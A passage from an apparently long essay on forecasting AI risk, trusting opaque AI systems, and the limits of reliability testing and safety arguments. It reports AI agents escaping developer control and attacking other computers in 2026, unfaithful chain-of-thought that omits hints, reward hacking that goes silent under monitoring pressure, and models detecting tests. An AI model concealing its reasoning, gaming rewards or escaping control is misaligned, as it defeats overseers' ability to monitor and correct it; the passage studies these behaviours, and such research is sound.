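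Sempere complains that some views like this cannot be proved wrong until AI has turned on humanity, and that people who hold them won't commit to predictions about the years before. In late 2021 MIRI published long conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him. Sempere notes that these did not lead to a series of $100,000 bets. He also says that MIRI failed to foresee the rise of large language models.

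The conversations did produce one useful comparison. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the researcher Paul Christiano gave 8 per cent. The result favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1, and his forecast was much better than that of the superforecasters, who gave 2.3 per cent. But the two men were arguing about whether progress would be sudden, and Christiano also thinks AI could be catastrophic.

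Calling Yudkowsky's view "unfalsifiable" is slightly unfair, because he would clearly have been wrong if people lived safely alongside vastly superhuman AI for a century. But as with any untestable model, the test comes after the decision, in this case the decision to build the AI. A fairer criticism is that his theory has passed few severe tests before that point. Repository engineers can't check their final outcome in advance either, but they can at least test the materials.

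### A scenario with dates

In April 2025 a group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

One of the models behind the dates used the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of the tasks they can usually complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This had been doubling every few months. In one version of the model, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

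T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T.

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

A physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique in June 2025. One objection was that the curve reaches infinity so quickly that AI's current capability hardly matters. Suppose the target is a task that takes a person a working year, about 2,000 hours. On this curve, AI reaches the target in about 34 months if its time horizon starts at 15 minutes, and in about 41 months if it starts at one second. A starting horizon 900 times shorter adds only seven months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, it would add nearly four years. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data badly and that the choice of curve was poorly justified.

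The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but they defended the speed-up. They argued that people can work on a project for as long as it takes, so a system with all the skills of a person would in effect have no limit on its time horizon, and steady doubling would never reach that point. This is a fair reason to expect a speed-up at some point, but it doesn't show that the speed-up had already started, or that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before instead of 2 per cent.

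The authors' dates have since moved in both directions. By January 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked with them, Eli Lifland's median was early 2032 and Daniel Kokotajlo's was late 2029. In April both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half, partly because time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. By November, Wennerberg reports, the group expected AI to match an AI company's own researchers sometime in 2027. It is sensible to change a forecast when new data arrive, but if one trend can move the date by a year and a half in a few months, the forecasts are too unstable to justify planning around a particular year.

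Despite its weak model, *AI 2027* has a good record so far. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 per cent. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 per cent and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. *AI 2027* underestimated some things. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

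Titotal's criticisms still stand, because a poor model can give a good forecast if its authors have good judgement or luck. The forecast's success is better evidence about Lifland and Kokotajlo's judgement of AI progress than about their equations. It provides almost no evidence about the ending with biological weapons, which depends on the goals AI systems would have, not on how soon they arrive.

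### Evidence that may come too late

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks AI could be extremely dangerous but has some sympathy with Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026), she compares science to a court, which refuses to hear rumours even when they would help it reach the right verdict. Scientists similarly insist on strict kinds of evidence. This lets people with very different opinions eventually agree, because the evidence becomes strong enough to outweigh their priors. She worries that if governments relaxed these standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI wisely.

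Testing predictions about unprecedented events can take decades. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and scientists took about 80 years to reach anything like a consensus. Cotra fears we won't have that long to settle disputes about AI. The technology has already changed faster than one experiment could measure it. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial that found AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When Cotra's colleagues tried to repeat it with newer tools, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on, because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI.

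Arrhenius made a speculative argument that deserved attention, but we remember him because he was right. Nobody has counted the equally careful speculations from 1896 that came to nothing. Cotra hopes that researchers can reach a consensus on AI risks much faster than they did on climate, partly by watching whose predictions come true. She doesn't ask governments to treat speculation as established fact.

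The tournament supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the probabilities are unreliable. So does a survey of the public by the same institute, in which people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high, so if a government shouldn't rely on 3 per cent, it shouldn't rely on 0.38 per cent or zero either. The tournament's participants seem to have understood this. When asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI.

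### How both sides scored 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' control during testing, and some attacked other organisations' computers. In September, people on both sides of the dispute reviewed how their views had held up.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admitted that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI would get better at hacking. But they thought the events supported their continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will become obvious while it is still fairly harmless. The agents had hidden their tracks badly and done little serious damage, and the public reaction was fierce. They saw the incidents mainly as a security failure,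 and were cautiously optimistic that better methods of controlling agents could keep up with the agents' abilities.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, wrote that AI agents "started breaking loose" during the same months, and complained that OpenAI had been slow to reveal what had happened. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, meaning the agents' aims were not the ones their developers intended. These researchers expect such failures to become more common and more harmful as agents learn to conceal their reasoning.

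Both sides could find support in such incidents because they were fairly likely under either theory. Suppose they had an 80 per cent chance of occurring under the pessimists' theory and a 60 per cent chance under the rival theory. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, so someone who had given the pessimists a 20 per cent chance of being right should raise it to 25 per cent after seeing the incidents.

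The events count against Kapoor and Narayanan's original expectation that companies would be careful, and the two researchers deserve credit for saying so. The events also count against older predictions that a superintelligence would appear with almost no warning. Cotra had noted in May that those predictions no longer resembled the world we live in. But someone can give up either idea and still keep their view on whether people will be able to control much more capable agents, the belief that matters most for policy.

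Having few known incidents in 2027 would not necessarily help settle the dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan could say that companies had improved their controls, and the pessimists could say that agents had learned to avoid detection. Outside investigators could test these explanations by searching the companies' records for incidents missed at the time. Both sides would first have to predict how many the investigators would find.

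## Should an opaque AI system be trusted for its record or its explanations?

Unlike a corrosion model, an AI system can be asked why it gave an answer, and it will usually offer a reason. A doctor who uses such a system to read scans might trust it because it has usually been right, or because the reasons it gives make sense. She cannot base her trust on having followed its computation, since a large language model (the kind of network behind chatbots) does billions of multiplications to produce each word.

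The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if human limitations make it impossible for the person to know them all. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that the computer may discard the steps before anyone can see them, or it may keep them all but leave too many for a person to check. Opacity also depends on what the person knows. An engineer who knows how a computer's circuits work can account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but most people cannot.

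Julian Newman, a critic of Humphreys, blames opacity on poor software engineering and thinks people can understand a well-designed program one part at a time. That may be true of a climate simulation, since people wrote its code. Studying the parts helps much less with a trained network, because nobody chose the billions of numbers inside it. Experts usually cannot say how the training data led to those numbers, which *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* calls training opacity, or why the numbers turn a particular input into a particular output, which it calls inference opacity.

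### Trusting the process

Durán and Formanek think people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque process if those results are usually correct, a view they call computational reliabilism. It adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup tomorrow more likely than a good cup made by luck on a bad machine does.

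Durán and Formanek wrote about computer simulations, though they think much of their account extends to other uses of computers. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- **Robustness.** Different models should give the same result. For example, one team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that represented travel between whole populations.
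- **A history of use**, including the failures.
- **Expert judgement**, which they consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Trust in a trained network is harder to support in this way. There are usually no equations it is supposed to solve, so verification can show only that the software runs as intended. Robustness, meaning agreement between different networks, is also less convincing if they learned from much the same data. Trust then depends mostly on validation and past use.

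Each source of evidence must also be reliable. A simulation that needs random starting points will give misleading results if its random-number generator isn't random, however carefully people check everything else. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. In their account, a reliable process will probably be reliable again in a *similar* situation. This creates a more practical difficulty, because even an excellent process can fail when it is given very different inputs.

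### Lithium and pneumonia

The philosopher Alex John London used medicine to argue that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for many years without knowing how they worked. London also observed that some treatments were based on causal theories that turned out to be false, according to *The Deception of Certainty*. Heart drugs that suppressed extra beats but killed patients illustrate this problem. He concluded that careful testing is often a better guide than theory, and that patients suffer when people value explanations over tests.

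Preferring a system for its explanations can also mean accepting more errors. Suppose an opaque system finds 95 of every 100 cancers and one that doctors can understand finds 90. A hospital that chooses the second will miss five more cancers in every hundred. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin replies that hospitals seldom have to make this choice, because researchers can usually build an understandable system that is just as accurate.

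*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on this dispute and finds no consensus. One common reply to London is that the results of a drug trial apply to new hospitals more reliably than the results of a test of an AI system. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development, but it could not grade many of the photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Another critic notes that doctors know their own reasons for prescribing lithium, so they would hesitate to give it to a patient unlike anyone in the trials.

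Blackman and Veerapen argue that doctors don't need an explanation of a system's output to compare a patient with the people in its training data. They add that a wrong answer can come with a sensible explanation. Both points are right, but the first helps only if doctors know which differences matter. Age and ethnicity are obvious differences to check, but the lighting in the clinic is less obvious.

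A case from the 1990s shows how hard this question can be. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, which learned readable rules from the same records, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients had died less often because hospitals had treated them intensively. The researchers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use the network.

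The network's record was genuine, but it came from patients who had received the usual care, and acting on its predictions would have changed that care. London could reply that he wants people to test a system in use, and that such a trial would have exposed the problem. But the trial might have exposed it only after some asthmatic patients had died at home. Reading the simpler model's rules was a much safer way to find it.

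Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, objects instead that patients deserve reasons even when the system is reliable. He would allow opaque systems only for patients in dire straits or when the doctor can confirm the answer independently. This is a good argument about how doctors should treat patients, but it gives no reason to think the system's answers are wrong.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

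The pneumonia rule was useful because it was part of the simpler model, but an AI system's explanation of itself may have little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which accurately represents the reasoning behind the output.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. Suppose the explanation mentions earlier convictions, but the prediction really depended on the defendant's postcode. The judge might have been suspicious of a prediction without an explanation, but the explanation removes that suspicion. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case.

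Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who already knew how the system worked would not need an explanation. They add that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a tool that claims to highlight the words a system relied on, but highlights random meaningful words when the system is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, which would improve their decisions without teaching them anything about how the system works.

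A check on an explanation is useful only if an unfaithful explanation could fail it. In 2018 researchers replaced the trained numbers in image-recognition networks with random ones, and found that some popular methods of explaining the networks still highlighted much the same parts of the images. Those methods could not have been explaining what the networks had learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the same standard to explanations in words, arguing that people should test them by changing something and seeing whether the system behaves as the explanation implies.

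A short explanation is unlikely to pass every such test, because it has to leave out most of the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, rather than look for a perfectly faithful one.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This appears to show working that people could not otherwise follow. Researchers have tested how much of it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

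In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that favoured one of the answers. If a system changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that in such cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length was not a sign of honesty. When the researchers trained systems in settings that rewarded exploiting hints, the systems did so increasingly often but mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

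Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight systems. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which systems acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the kind of hint, and was 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to a user's opinion.

A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the systems recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, people who see only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

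These percentages are less precise than they look, because the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same cases in three ways. Other tests of faithfulness also disagree with one another, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating them as an open problem.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found systems that gave the same answer to two questions requiring opposite answers, and justified it differently each time. Someone who saw only one answer might have found its justification reasonable. Systems trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

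### Penalising what a system writes

A chain of thought can be useful without being completely faithful. Someone checking it for cheating only needs to find signs often enough, and plans to cheat are easy to catch when they are written out openly. Developers may then be tempted to penalise such plans during training.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released product, that put this kind of pressure on a system's written reasoning. The run involved reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention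 rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

If hacks increased in proportion to those features, from 100 to 126, silent hacks increased from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the mentions to stop, though it comes from only one small run.

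Developers can learn from a system's written reasoning only as long as the system keeps reasoning in writing, even if they put no pressure on that reasoning. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a paper that asked developers to report such changes.

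### Giving explanations a record of their own

One way to combine the two standards is to score an explanation by how well it helps people predict what the system will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had them explain their answers. The researchers then chose a second patient who differed from the first in one or two respects, such as age. Another AI system, the predictor, guessed what the first system would say about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

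The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent, which is the share of its errors that the explanations removed. A score of zero means that they did not help, and a negative score means that they made its predictions less accurate.

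Mayne and colleagues tested 18 systems on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. Explanations from all 18 helped predictors, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with both human and AI predictors in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the system, were so misleading that all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. That explanation sounded reasonable, but one further question refuted it, because GPT-5.2 swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

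Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated system that had given the same answer. The unrelated system had no access to what happened inside the first, yet its explanations were almost as useful. For the GPT-5 systems, the score was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes, and the gap was smaller in the other four families. The researchers see the gap as evidence that the systems have some special knowledge of themselves. That seems right, but the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

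The results are worse for mistakes and unusual behaviour in answers to open-ended questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that explanations from two of Alibaba's Qwen systems gave predictors no overall help in such cases. After further training in how to explain themselves, the systems gave more confident and specific explanations, but these were often wrong. The new explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, perhaps because the strong ones abandoned better guesses of their own. People worried about safety mostly want explanations of unusual behaviour, so these results matter more to them than the success with heart patients.

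Scoring explanations this way is still better than asking whether they sound right, because it gives them a predictive record. But researchers can score only the predictions they can check. They can give a system a thousand more patients, but can't safely give it control of a real power grid to see whether it behaves as it said it would. A system that always explains itself honestly would score the same on the patients as one that does so only when it has nothing to gain by lying, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, as it was for the two corrosion models. Mayne and colleagues say they don't know whether their results would hold for a system with a reason to mislead. They also saw occasional signs that systems could tell they were being tested.

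### Honesty by design

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by arguing from how a system was trained. Yoshua Bengio leads a project called Scientist AI, which aims to build a system that estimates probabilities without having goals. The researchers call a system "honest" if its answers depend only on its data and starting assumptions, and not on the effects of those answers.

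The training data would separate facts from claims. If an engineer wrote that a bridge is safe, the data would record only that she wrote it. The predictor would have to estimate whether the bridge is safe as part of explaining why she wrote it. People could then ask about the bridge itself and get more than an imitation of what an engineer would say.

Training would also never reward or penalize Bengio and colleagues' predictor for the effects of its answers, though the predictor may forecast those effects. Developers often train chatbots, by contrast, to give answers that people rate highly, which can teach them to flatter. A separate safeguard would withhold an answer if the predictor estimated that releasing it was too likely to cause harm.

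The remaining danger is that training produces a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that could not come about through one chance mistake. To get such a plan past the safeguard, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way, usually across many questions. They prove that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Suppose all the predictors that training could randomly start from are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a hundred billion, the limit is one in ten, which is too high to be reassuring.

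The argument therefore needs four assumptions:

1. Dangerous predictors are extremely rare at every level of fit.
2. Training does not happen to favour them much.
3. No information about the consequences of the predictor's answers gets into training as a reward or a reason for choosing one version over another.
4. Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the result.

Developers could largely enforce the third assumption and audit the fourth, but the first two are harder. Good predictors are extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them because it rewards accuracy. The rarity of dangerous networks is therefore reassuring only if nothing that training rewards tends to go with being dangerous. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing should, since training gives no signal towards harm. Critics worry that a network might develop its own goals because they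 help it predict. The reply is that such a network would still have to make coordinated errors, which training does not reward. This is plausible, but the proof assumes, without showing, that C is small.

Even a perfectly honest predictor could be wrong, just as Le Verrier was wrong about Vulcan though presumably honest. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that other people build around the predictor. They leave open whether the data would contain enough information to recognise a new hazard. They have not yet specified a complete method for separating facts from claims, and they accept that a network might contain beliefs it cannot put into words.

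Their argument has one advantage over a system's own account of itself: outsiders can test parts of it without relying on anything the system writes. Researchers could train thousands of small predictors, some with feedback about consequences and some without, and count how many underestimate harm in a coordinated way. A high count among those without the feedback would seriously weaken the second assumption. A count of zero among 3,000 would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate below about one in a thousand for predictors of that size.

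## How much confidence can testing and argument supply?

A run of tests without a failure cannot show that failures are impossible, but it does limit how common they can be. Suppose each test has the same chance, p, of failing, and the tests are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results:

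(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, testers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in n tests, so they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.) Testing 3,000 small predictors without a failure would therefore suggest a failure rate below about one in a thousand.

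Higher confidence takes more tests. Engineers need 4,603 successes to be 99 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, according to *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004). If there is one failure, they need 6,635. These numbers are manageable for many systems, but some targets are far stricter.

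### A billion flight hours

Aviation's target for a critical system, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The overall risk is higher because each aircraft has many critical systems.

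By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of non-stop flying, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets the target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

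Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In an experiment with six programs, removing the first few bugs cut one program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. But the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later ones take much longer to find. If the trends continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

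The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority answer. If each version has a one-in-a-million chance of error on a given input, and their errors are independent, the chance that two are wrong together is about three in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

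Testers also cannot easily find out whether a particular set of versions is independent enough. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independence would imply joint failures about three times in ten billion hours, but the true rate might be once in ten million. Even at that higher rate, a century of testing would have a better than 90 per cent chance of showing no joint failure.

### Even odds

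Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a run of success implies about the future for someone with no other information. They supposed that such a person starts by treating every possible failure rate, λ, as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes's rule gives each rate a weight of t₀e^(−λt₀), so high rates become very improbable. The chance of surviving another t hours at a given rate is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the rates gives

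t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of surviving that long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, a 10 per cent chance of surviving another 9,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about what they have built. But a short test adds little to what the engineers already believed. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer watches a system run for 1,000 hours and concludes that it has a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46 per cent before the test began.

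The developer's earlier successes can justify only limited prior confidence. If the only evidence is that a team's last n products met their target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is about 92 per cent. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, someone also has to establish that the first ten products met it.

### Tests that resemble use

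All these calculations assume that the system will face the same mix of situations in use as in the tests. None of the shuttle's 24 successful launches took place on a morning as cold as *Challenger*'s, and an AI developer's staged tests may differ from real use in ways the system can detect. Littlewood and Strigini note that even an ordinary operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others.

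Cheaper computing has made long tests easier but has not removed this problem. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation, but must then worry about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results (the test oracle) can recognise a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect.

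Some researchers use aviation's safety target as a model for AI safety. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats it only as an analogy. Aviation engineers can define catastrophic failure and have decades of accident data. People trying to keep advanced AI systems aligned with human values have no comparable figures, and the systems keep changing. Navaie's more modest principle is that evidence should be stronger when the possible harm is worse or harder to reverse.

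### The chance that the argument is wrong

Since nobody can test for 340,000 years, engineers and scientists often rely on an argument that failure is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

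P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, so it would hardly matter if the report had said one in a trillion instead.

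A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

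An argument can go wrong in its theory, in its model of the case or in its calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program supplied figures in imperial units to another that required metric ones.

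The Castle Bravo test relied on a faulty model. On 1 March 1954, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. They understood the relevant theory, but they had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, and it supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The same laboratory had correctly calculated that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, so excellent physicists who know the stakes can get such calculations right or wrong.

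### Black holes in Geneva

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists at first relied on Stephen Hawking's theory, which implies that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. But nobody had ever observed this evaporation, and two physicists had suggested using colliders to test whether it happens. Critics reasonably asked whether the collider's safety should depend on a theory that its results might refute.

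Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 with evidence from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been striking planets and stars for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider can produce. If such collisions make dangerous black holes, they should already have done visible damage. The Earth's survival doesn't quite rule out danger from the collider, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move very fast and, if it had no electric charge, might pass straight through the planet, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Giddings and Mangano calculated that any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers can still see them.

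The case for safety had moved from a theory of what black holes should do to a record of what has happened to stars. The new argument could also be wrong, because physicists still need theory to connect the stars with the collider. But it doesn't depend on Hawking being right, and someone who doubts one argument can still rely on the other.

An earlier collider, on Long Island in New York, shows that such arguments can be flawed. Physicists had estimated that it had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a dangerous kind of matter. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance that something was wrong. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. Our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such disasters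 were common in the universe, anyone able to discuss them would live on a planet that had escaped. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A probability that small can follow from a set of assumptions, but no physicist can be that sure the assumptions are correct.

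### Objections to the formula

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues reply that this is true of most estimates, but that when a risk is estimated at one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher and only very slightly lower.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If the reader of the report had put P(X | not A) at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total would have stayed at about one in a billion. The total can therefore change a thousandfold because of a number that is largely guesswork.

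Ord and colleagues accept that the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed is hard to estimate, but they think this is a reason not to be complacent. Suppose society would accept a risk from the Large Hadron Collider equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had even a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought physicists should argue for such a low figure, not assume it. This demand is fair, and the best response is to ask how plausible the catastrophe would be if nobody had written the safety report.

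That question also helps answer the objection that the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because any argument that pencils are safe might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that the world seems just as likely to end if we don't drop the pencil. Critics of a collider could also at least describe a mechanism for disaster, but nobody has a plausible account of how a pencil could destroy the world, so the risk would be negligible even if the argument for its safety were terrible.

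Ord and colleagues admit that the formula applies to their own paper too. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10 per cent chance that the right figure is one in a million brings the average to about one in ten million.

Arguments can be good enough even though the chance of a flaw never reaches zero, because a second, independent argument can make that chance much smaller. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

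### Believing that there are no faults

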